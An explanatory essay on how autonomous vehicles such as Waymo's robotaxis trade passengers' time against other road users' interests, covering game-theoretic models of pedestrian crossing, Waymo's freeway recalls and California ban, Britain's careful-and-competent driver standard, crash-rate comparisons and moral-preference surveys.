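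Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, preferred Waymo's old driving style. He was crossing in front of a waiting Waymo and was caught off guard when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. The car may have calculated correctly that it could not hit him, but Schreiber could not see that calculation. Tolksdorf and colleagues raised the same problem about overtaking through a driver's blind spot.

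Cossette Drossler, the resident who passed on the story about the stop sign, does not want to wait behind a car that makes a full stop on an empty street, and she makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe. But she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it is safe. Her views are consistent, because when people excuse drivers for breaking a rule, they usually assume the drivers looked first, and they have had a lifetime to learn how well human drivers do that.

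On a Friday night in September 2025, two San Bruno officers looking for drunk drivers were discussing how Waymos had started to drive more like people when one of the cars made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over, and an operator apologised through a speaker. KGO's *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) reported that the police issued no citation because there was no driver to cite. A California law due to take effect in July 2026 would let police cite the operators of driverless vehicles. Until then, Waymo did not risk the fine that a human driver would for the same turn, so it lacked one of the ordinary reasons to obey a minor rule.

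### Why pedestrians can hold up a car that always yields

The argument that caution can fail also has support from outside Waymo. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would treat autonomous vehicles. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian decides whether to step out, and the driver decides whether to yield.

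In its simplest form, the pedestrian's decision is a comparison. The pedestrian crosses if

time saved > *p* × harm

where *p* is the probability that the vehicle will not yield, and harm is how bad being hit would be, measured in the same units as the time saved. Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 and being hit costs 1,000. The pedestrian then crosses if *p* is below 0.001. If one driver in 500 is drunk or looking at a phone, *p* is 0.002 and the pedestrian waits, even though 499 drivers out of 500 would have stopped. A few bad drivers thus make pedestrians give way to all the good ones.

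If a car always yields, *p* is zero and the pedestrian crosses every time, however severe the harm would be, because *p* multiplied by any harm is zero. But no real car can stop instantly. With the response time and braking from the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (half a second and 4 m/s²), a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 17.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian who steps out closer than that risks being hit. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) therefore limits its argument to places where sight lines and speeds leave enough room to brake.

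If pedestrians learn that the car always yields, its passengers' trips will take longer. In a hypothetical trip where somebody steps out once on each of 20 blocks and every stop takes eight seconds, the passengers lose 2 minutes 40 seconds. If each pedestrian saves ten seconds and the car carries one passenger with nobody behind it, each stop still saves two seconds overall. But if three other cars with one occupant each are queuing behind, each stop delays people by a total of 32 seconds and saves the pedestrian only ten. Always yielding can therefore reduce total delay on a quiet street and increase it on a busy one.

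Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond to pedestrians' advantage over autonomous vehicles by protecting traffic speeds with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or by accepting slower cars and designing streets around people on foot. He expects other road users to benefit from the vehicles' caution too. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and autonomous vehicles could cut in front of each other, because the car behind will brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, his model implies that this disadvantage in city traffic could slow the adoption of autonomous vehicles. Ludwick's remark about expanding in San Francisco fits that prediction, though Waymo has not said that pedestrians were the reason.

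There is some evidence that people do behave this way. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) tested a yellow signal which meant that a vehicle had detected the pedestrian and would stop if they entered its path. Pedestrians stepped into the road at once, waiting significantly less than they did without the signal. When some vehicles showed a blue signal, meaning that they would not stop, people waited longer at the kerb and in the middle of the road. As far as is known, Waymo's cars never signalled this plainly whether they would stop, so pedestrians in San Francisco would have had to learn from experience.

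Other drivers can also learn that robotaxis give way. Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious, and one said that other drivers dare to cut in because the robotaxi will not compete for its place, and it then brakes hard.

The game greatly simplifies how people behave. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and observed 32 pairs of people. Their behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not match the predictions of conventional game theory. Many pedestrians presumably wait out of politeness or habit, or because they don't trust the car. The basic argument still holds because it only requires that enough people take advantage of a car to slow it down, but it can't be used to predict how many will.

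### A car that sometimes keeps going

If always yielding encourages people to step out in front of a car, one remedy is for the car to yield only most of the time. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach to a crossing point into small squares and short turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle both choose to go fast (two squares) or slow (one square), without knowing the other's choice. The first time one slows and the other does not, the faster one gets to pass first. If neither ever slows, they collide.

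A version with a single turn shows how the calculation works. Let yielding cost *c* seconds and a collision cost *U* seconds, meaning the amount of time a person would give up to avoid one. Yielding costs *c* whatever the other party does. Going costs *U* if the other party also goes, which happens with probability *q*. The two choices are equally good when *qU* = *c*, so

*q* = *c* / *U*

A pedestrian is better off yielding if the probability that the vehicle keeps going is higher than *q*. With *c* at 1 and *U* at 1,000, *q* is 0.001, the same threshold as in the crossing game. In the full model, each party becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer but is never certain to, so a vehicle that follows this strategy always has a small chance of not giving way.

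Nobody could put that on a public road if the threat were a collision, because the car would have to be programmed to hit a small fraction of the people who step in front of it. Every ranking of rules discussed so far puts avoiding collisions first. Soni and Fox suggest replacing the rare collision with a frequent small penalty. A car that comes uncomfortably close invades a pedestrian's personal space, and if people dislike that enough, it may deter them from stepping in front of the car without anyone being hit.

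Their vehicle carried one person and moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The researchers asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each, taking small steps so that their speed was in proportion to the vehicle's. Every half second, the vehicle chose between full and half speed, using a *U* of 100 seconds. When the researchers fitted the model to the pedestrians' choices, the best value was only 3 seconds. The fitted model matched the pedestrians closely. If the vehicle had not yielded first, hardly any pedestrians had yielded four metres from the crossing point, but almost all had by the time they reached it.

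The volunteers were plainly not afraid of being run over, since anyone who expected that would give up far more than three seconds to avoid it. Soni and Fox think the low value suggests that people were protecting their personal space. It may equally reflect how harmless a car seems at a fifth of walking pace or less, with someone on board ready to stop it. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but that rate is a poor guide to real streets because the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The experiment also had no car that always yielded, so it did not measure how much time the strategy saves.

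Its most revealing result may be the three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the person holding the safety switch and would have been less aggressive without the switch. They knew that something would always stop the car, and they behaved as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

A car that moves off the moment a pedestrian has passed, as in Schreiber's encounter at the crosswalk, saves its passenger a second. It also makes pedestrians uneasy, which teaches them that the car will not wait indefinitely. Nothing suggests that Waymo intends this second effect. But any driving style that discourages people from stepping out must either delay them or make them less comfortable, including those who had no intention of taking advantage of the car.

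### Social value orientation as a weight on other people

Psychologists have a measure of how much people care about others' gains compared with their own, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into the planner. It expresses a driver's attitude as an angle, *φ*:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other driver's reward

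At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. Someone with a negative angle gains from the other's loss. Psychologists measure the angle in laboratory tests by how people divide money or points with a stranger. *How does inquisitiveness matter for generativity and happiness?* lists the usual categories as competitive below about −12°, individualist from there to 22°, prosocial from 22° to 57°, and altruist above 57°.

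Dividing the formula by cos *φ* gives the driver's own reward plus tan *φ* times the other driver's, so tan *φ* is equivalent to the weight *w* in the invented left turn. If the formula includes only the passenger's delay and the oncoming driver's braking, and a point of braking counts the same as a second of delay, the vehicle goes at once when its angle is below 37°, creeps between 37° and 72°, and waits above 72°. Vehicles at 30° and 45° would both be prosocial by the psychologists' categories, but the one at 30° would force the oncoming driver to brake hard and the one at 45° would not.

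Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict what people will do. Their planner estimates each driver's angle from how they move, then treats the encounter as a game in which everyone chooses the best response to everyone else. MIT News explained that existing autonomous vehicles drove so conservatively partly because they treated all humans as acting the same way. A vehicle waiting to merge needs a very large gap if any driver might refuse to let it in. If it can detect that a driver is slowing to make room, it can go. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* reports that including the angle reduced prediction errors by 25% on 92 recorded merges by human drivers.

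Better predictions like these could make a car more assertive even if it gave the same weight to other road users' interests. For example, if Waymo's cars became better at recognising when another driver was giving way, they would wait less often. Observers in San Francisco would see the same quick starts if the cars instead gave less weight to other drivers' interests.

One drawback of the method is that a planner can merge in front of drivers it recognises as considerate and wait for selfish ones, so only the considerate drivers lose time, a little at each encounter. Human drivers do this to each other too, but a fleet running one planner would do it consistently. A designer could counter this by giving the vehicle a higher angle, but could not use the 92 merges to decide how high, because they show only how people drive.

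The formula also covers only two parties, so in the left turn the designer would still have to decide whether to add the queue's delay to the vehicle's own reward, the other driver's, or neither.

### When nobody can tell who is going

A cautious car can cause trouble when other road users can't tell what it is doing. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a study by Brown and colleagues, who analysed videos of self-driving cars in real traffic that people had posted on social media. It calls the main finding the "halting problem". The cars often stopped for no obvious reason, which left other drivers unsure whether the cars were yielding. In some videos, the car seemed to be waiting for another driver but began to move just as that driver did. Both then stopped again, and for a moment neither could get past.

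Human drivers usually avoid this by waving, flashing their headlights, or rolling forward early enough to make their intention clear. A car whose planner replans ten times a second can fail to signal clearly without breaking any rule. If it slows because the other car might go, then speeds up because the other car has slowed, each plan is reasonable by itself, but the other driver can't tell from the sequence of movements whether it will yield.

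Hesitation in these stand-offs delays both cars, unlike cases in which one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose that each of two cars needs four seconds to clear a junction. If one goes immediately, the other waits four seconds. If both first hesitate for three seconds, one loses three seconds and the other seven. Each loses three seconds more than if the same car had gone first immediately, so the hesitation is not Pareto-optimal. This is the best argument for Waymo's change. It also supports Margines's claim about predictability, because an assertive car makes it obvious to the other driver who is going first.

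But a car could also be predictable by making it clear that it will wait, for instance by stopping well back from the junction and staying there. Waymo's early cars may have been predictable in this way, since Bindley reports that people knew a Waymo would always let them go first. The need for clarity therefore justifies ending the hesitation, but does not by itself justify favouring the passenger.

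The videos don't show how often this happens, because people post the cars that behave strangely and not the many that drive normally. The videos do suggest that a planner can misread an informal signal in either direction. One interviewee in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* made a similar point, saying that a human driver can judge whether a pedestrian wants to cross.

### School buses, work zones and police directions

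The failures that led to official action also involved situations that most human drivers recognise from context. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended, the signals that hold traffic while children get on or off, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. MotorBiscuit reports that schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and that the federal road safety agency had opened an investigation. Robotaxi recalls of this kind are usually software updates, and the cars stay on the road.

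Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them after its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over the same fault. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it entered a work zone, passing construction signs and flashing lights while police pursued it. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

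Waymo made corrections and resumed the service, but the problem returned. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo driverless cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere else the same day. It pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

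The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. The company may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and it continues to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* says it covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand.

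No regulator or reporter appears to have linked any of these failures to the more assertive driving style, and Waymo has not said they are connected. The failures followed the change, but this is weak evidence of a link because the company was also adding cars, cities and freeways. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the company's problems to its cars meeting more and more situations that they have no script for. Riggs, the professor who had documented the assertive driving, gave a similar explanation after the ban. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he told a television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and still fail to understand the context.

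A connection is still possible. Going around a stopped school bus takes almost the same movement as going around a stopped delivery truck. Passing a slow car is usually routine, but passing a patrol car in a traffic break is dangerous. The more readily a planner passes obstacles, the more it depends on recognising the few it must not pass. A very cautious planner might have stayed behind all of them, which would have annoyed people but put a child crossing the road in less danger. Testing this would require running the old and new software through the same situations, and Waymo does not appear to have published such a comparison.

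The failures also show a limit of putting safety first in a list of rules. A rule against passing a school bus protects children only if the software detects that the stop arm is out. An officer's hand signals are harder to handle because they override the traffic light the vehicle would otherwise obey. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer. Obeying every gesture would make the vehicle easy to misdirect, but if it ignored them all it would drive into closed roads.

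### Who gained and who lost

Waymo's passengers benefited most obviously from the assertive style, because they spent less time behind double-parked cars. Waymo gained a service it could expand. People stuck behind a robotaxi also benefited when it went around a blocked lane instead of waiting. Drivers who used to go first at every four-way stop lost a small privilege that no rule had given them, so it is hard to call the change unfair to them. Pedestrians like Schreiber have a better complaint, because they did not order the ride, they save no time by it, and its assertive driving makes crossing the road less comfortable.

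Waymo would answer that its cars are also safer. It reports that they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of driving more assertively. It also leaves out cases where a pedestrian is alarmed or another driver brakes suddenly but no crash follows. Because Waymo's cars continuously track the people around them, the company could count how often others braked hard or jumped back near its cars before and after the change, and compare any difference with the time its passengers saved.

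The freeway ban reversed who gained and who lost. Road workers gained protection from cars that had repeatedly entered their work zones. Passengers lost the quickest route for many trips, and Waymo lost much of its appeal for airport trips, which Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, described as a large part of the business it could win. The DMV imposed a constraint instead of weighing passengers' time against the danger to workers on each trip. Waymo had to show that road workers would be safe before it could take passengers on freeways again.

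## The careful and competent driver as a legal and technical standard

A government can decide whether to allow a driverless vehicle on its roads by asking whether it drives at least as safely as some reference driver, without having to know what optimal driving is. This sets a minimum level of safety, above which designers may choose what the planner optimises, much as they may within the limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But somebody still has to choose the reference driver and find a way to tell whether a vehicle matches it.

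### Two aims in British law

Britain's safety standard for automated vehicles is based on a careful driver rather than an average one. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel safely by itself. The principles must aim to ensure both that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would have been without those vehicles.

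A fleet could easily achieve only one of the two aims. Suppose that average drivers have four crashes per million miles and careful and competent drivers have two. A fleet with three crashes per million miles fails the first aim, but if it replaces 100 million miles of average driving, it meets the second by reducing crashes from 400 to 300. A fleet with two crashes per million miles meets the first aim. But suppose it replaces the same 100 million miles and drives 220 million itself, because some of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train and it drives some miles without passengers. Crashes then rise from 400 to 440, so the fleet fails the second aim.

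In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government expects vehicles that drive like careful people to make the roads safer, because the average driving standard includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. This is true if the vehicles replace average driving mile for mile, but the government's reasoning doesn't account for extra traffic.

### What the draft statement asks for

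The draft statement in the consultation paper sets the standard at equivalence to careful and competent driving, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the draft, and that requiring more would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought equivalence was unambitious, given what the vehicles can do. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

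The call for evidence did not produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. The draft therefore describes behaviour in ten principles, which include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being predictable. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test, in which the reference is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

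The principles offer little help when road users' interests conflict. Under one of them, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a fleet reduces serious injuries among car occupants from 100 to 50 but increases them among cyclists from 20 to 25. The total falls from 120 to 75, so the roads are safer overall. According to the consultation paper, overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, and the fleet fails that test. Under the draft wording, somebody would have to decide whether the 25% increase for cyclists is disproportionate.

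Under another principle, vehicles should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that this sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports the draft in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* but wants regulators to apply it flexibly and judge behaviour in context. Flexibility would matter for a vehicle stuck behind a delivery truck, because the principle on obeying traffic law has no stated exception. The Act is less strict, because a vehicle counts as travelling legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

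The statement was still a draft in October 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS, and the transport department still had to analyse the responses and get both Houses of Parliament to approve the statement. The government cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until the statement takes effect. CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027. Driverless taxis and buses have a separate permit scheme, for which the government laid regulations in April 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

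### A simulated driver to measure against

Engineers can test a vehicle by comparing it with a simulated careful and competent driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that the simulated driver must be skilled, because comparison with a poor driver could let an unsafe vehicle pass.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user creates a conflict. Waymo compares how well its software avoids collisions and injuries with how well a model called NIEON does. NIEON represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo set a stricter standard for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by giving the model a quicker response in them than in conflicts with vehicles.

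NIEON mainly predicts when a driver would react. Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver, also predicts what the driver would do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it, which Waymo and Delft University of Technology conducted together and published in *Nature Communications*. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to minimise surprise by seeking out what they expect and prefer to observe. A driver expects to make progress in their own lane without hitting anything. If an oncoming car swerves into that lane, the driver looks for an action that will make events match those expectations again.

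The model starts by judging another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast its image grows, and it misses changes too slight for a person to notice. It then generates many possible futures for that vehicle, favouring those that follow driving norms. Once the other vehicle breaks a norm, the model takes further violations more seriously. Meanwhile, it keeps a running total of how badly its own current plan seems likely to turn out. When this total reaches a threshold, the model tries out a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy:

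expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is higher when the driver keeps their speed, stays in lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, leaves a safe margin, and avoids a collision or at least makes it less severe. Epistemic value is higher for plans that would reduce the driver's uncertainty. Epistemic value made little difference in these tests because a driver in a sudden conflict has few ways to learn more.

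In one simulation, the simulated driver is following another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The driver's car therefore travels 21 metres in the 1.4 seconds before it begins to slow down.

The Reference Driver therefore also optimises its own objective function, whose weights determine, for example, whether it tends to brake hard or leave its lane. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand until its behaviour resembled that of human drivers when a car ahead braked suddenly and when an oncoming car steered towards the driver's lane.

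They then tested the model, without further adjustment, in a third situation, where a car turns right at a junction into the path of a driver who has priority. The human responses came from a driving simulator in Canada, with 26 participants in each of two versions. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like the participants, it avoided most collisions when the other car pulled away from the stop line, but often crashed when that car drove through without stopping. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about how people respond, although it comes from only one new situation with one other vehicle.

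A model that drives like a person also crashes in situations where people do. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A vehicle that crashed in 80% of these encounters would match the Reference Driver, which only has to find the plan that a person would, but it would fall short of an optimiser, which would be expected to find a better plan that could avoid many of the crashes.

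It is less clear that the simulated driver is careful and competent. Waymo (2026) describes the model that way and says it can also represent a driver who anticipates danger. The simulated driver never looks at a phone, which makes it better than many real drivers. But the published tests all concern a driver's response to another vehicle's sudden move, and none involves a pedestrian or cyclist. In 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. In such a case, a vehicle may compare well with a driver who reacts when the child appears but poorly with one who slowed down on seeing the school.

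Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which uses the model to assess how well its software avoids crashes. Outsiders can inspect the method because the paper was peer reviewed and the research code is available, though only for non-commercial use. The settings matter as much as the method, since a model with a higher threshold for replanning would react later and be easier to outperform. Waymo is working with regulators and standards bodies towards a consensus on such models. Its announcement includes no results comparing its own vehicles with the new model.

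### Counting crashes

Crash records allow driverless vehicles to be compared with human drivers without simulating anyone. The most thorough independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compares Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

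The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, these Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

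The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from the study's rates. The last column gives Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval for the uncertainty due to chance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
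| Running into the car in front | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The overall difference is far too large to be chance. The evidence for people outside cars is much weaker, and for cyclists the figures are compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate. No Waymo in the study had a fatal crash, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. The British draft sets no numerical target because vehicles seeking authorisation will not have driven far enough in Britain to prove that they meet one.

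Some of the difference in injuries arises because 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, while a car with a human driver always has somebody in it who could be hurt. The locations compared also match only roughly. In the San Francisco region, for example, the human figures include Oakland and other areas outside Waymo's territory. The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

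Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. According to *Automated vehicles*, it found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and the company claims 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The last figure looks very different from the IIHS result for cyclists, but it counts only crashes with injuries. The two studies broadly agree, though they are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same miles and the IIHS took its mileage from Waymo. Both end before the reports of more assertive driving in June 2025 and before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so neither can show whether those changes made crashes more common.

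### Average drivers or careful ones

The human drivers in these comparisons include those who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "better than nothing" but far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than humans does not make a vehicle safe, but they argue that it is legitimate to compare it either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, complains that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the toll of human driving.

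Britain's two aims, safer roads overall and vehicles that match a careful and competent driver, need different benchmarks. The average driver is the right benchmark for the first, because the drivers whom robotaxis replace presumably include some bad ones. The second needs a higher one, so under the draft statement, comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

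The IIHS figures don't separate out careful drivers, but they imply that careful drivers would need 68% fewer crashes than average drivers to match Waymo. That would be hard to achieve through care alone, because careful drivers can't prevent every crash that others cause. In San Francisco they would need only 35% fewer, which seems much more attainable. The evidence that Waymo beats a careful driver is therefore weaker in San Francisco, where its driving style has attracted the most attention.

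Teoh and colleagues warn that the benefit of robotaxis could shrink or reverse if they add traffic. At the study's overall crash rates, Waymo's vehicles would have to drive about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of crashes rose, assuming that the extra traffic did not make other people crash more. In San Francisco, the figure is about 1.5 miles.

### What a crash rate leaves out

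If a robotaxi waits five minutes behind a double-parked car with ten people stuck behind it, those people lose a total of 50 minutes, but the crash rate does not change. Hard braking that prevents a crash doesn't affect the rate either. A company could therefore improve its crash rate by making its vehicles more timid, while making things worse for everyone behind them. Streetsblog points out that the IIHS study also leaves out vehicles that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Passing a stopped school bus is always dangerous, but crash figures include it only when it causes injury or damage.

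A single collision rate also doesn't show who is hit. A fleet that had fewer minor collisions between cars but more collisions with cyclists could lower its total rate, because collisions between cars are much more common. Regulators would need to publish a separate rate for each group of road users, and, based on the table above, they would probably need far more than 50 million miles of driving to make those rates informative.

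Traffic violations can reveal some dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. California's law on driverless vehicles, with a start date of July 2026, lets police send the operator a notice of a violation, so an illegal U-turn like the one in San Bruno goes on record even if nobody was near enough to be in danger.

The number of notices depends on where officers are and what they choose to pursue. They may watch robotaxis more closely than other cars, and human drivers commit many violations that nobody records, so comparing notices per mile with ordinary traffic tickets per mile could mislead in either direction. Notices also cover only driving that breaks a rule. A vehicle may break no rule when it hesitates at a junction while a queue builds up behind it, or when it takes a gap and leaves another driver to slow down.

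## Asking the public to set the weights

A standard such as careful and competent driving rules out dangerous vehicles, but a designer can't use it to decide how many seconds a passenger must save to justify making another driver brake. Geisslinger and colleagues, among others, want society to decide such things. That requires finding out what people prefer and combining their preferences when they disagree. The best-known attempts began with questions about fatal accidents.

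### Approving of one car and wanting another

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about cars that must kill either pedestrians or their own passenger. They ran six surveys on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each participant 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it matched the level in the first survey.

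The answers changed when Bonnefon and colleagues asked what people would buy. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with somebody else, and even those who imagined a family member rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged morality and 50 when they chose for other people's cars, but only 33 when they considered what to buy.

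Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose a million people each take one trip a day, and once a day a car has to choose between its one passenger and ten pedestrians. (Real cases would be far rarer.) If every car minimises deaths, one person dies each day, so each person's daily risk is one in a million. If every car protects its passenger, ten people die each day, and the risk is ten in a million. Yet whatever the others choose, riding in a protective car lowers a person's own risk by one in a million.

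Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but in the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths if it made people keep driving themselves for longer.

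That conclusion relies heavily on what people said about a product they could not yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not reflect the real situation. People now ride in Waymo's cars every day without knowing how the software weighs their safety against other people's. They may assume that it protects them, or they may hardly think about the question.

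The surveys show that people give different answers as citizens and as passengers. Anyone who wants to take weights from the public has to decide which role to ask people to answer in.

### Forty million forced choices

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

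Each user saw a car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The website varied nine things, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it combined these at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately.

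The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so when the two were opposed, they spared the young about three times out of four. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion changed the strength of these preferences slightly but never reversed any of them.

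Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that followed these results would have to give the same car different weights in different countries.

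Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their users chose to take part and are not representative of their countries' populations. They also acknowledge that the outcomes in the game were unrealistically certain. Users knew exactly who would die and what kind of people they were, whereas a planner works with probabilities and may not be able to distinguish a child from a short adult.

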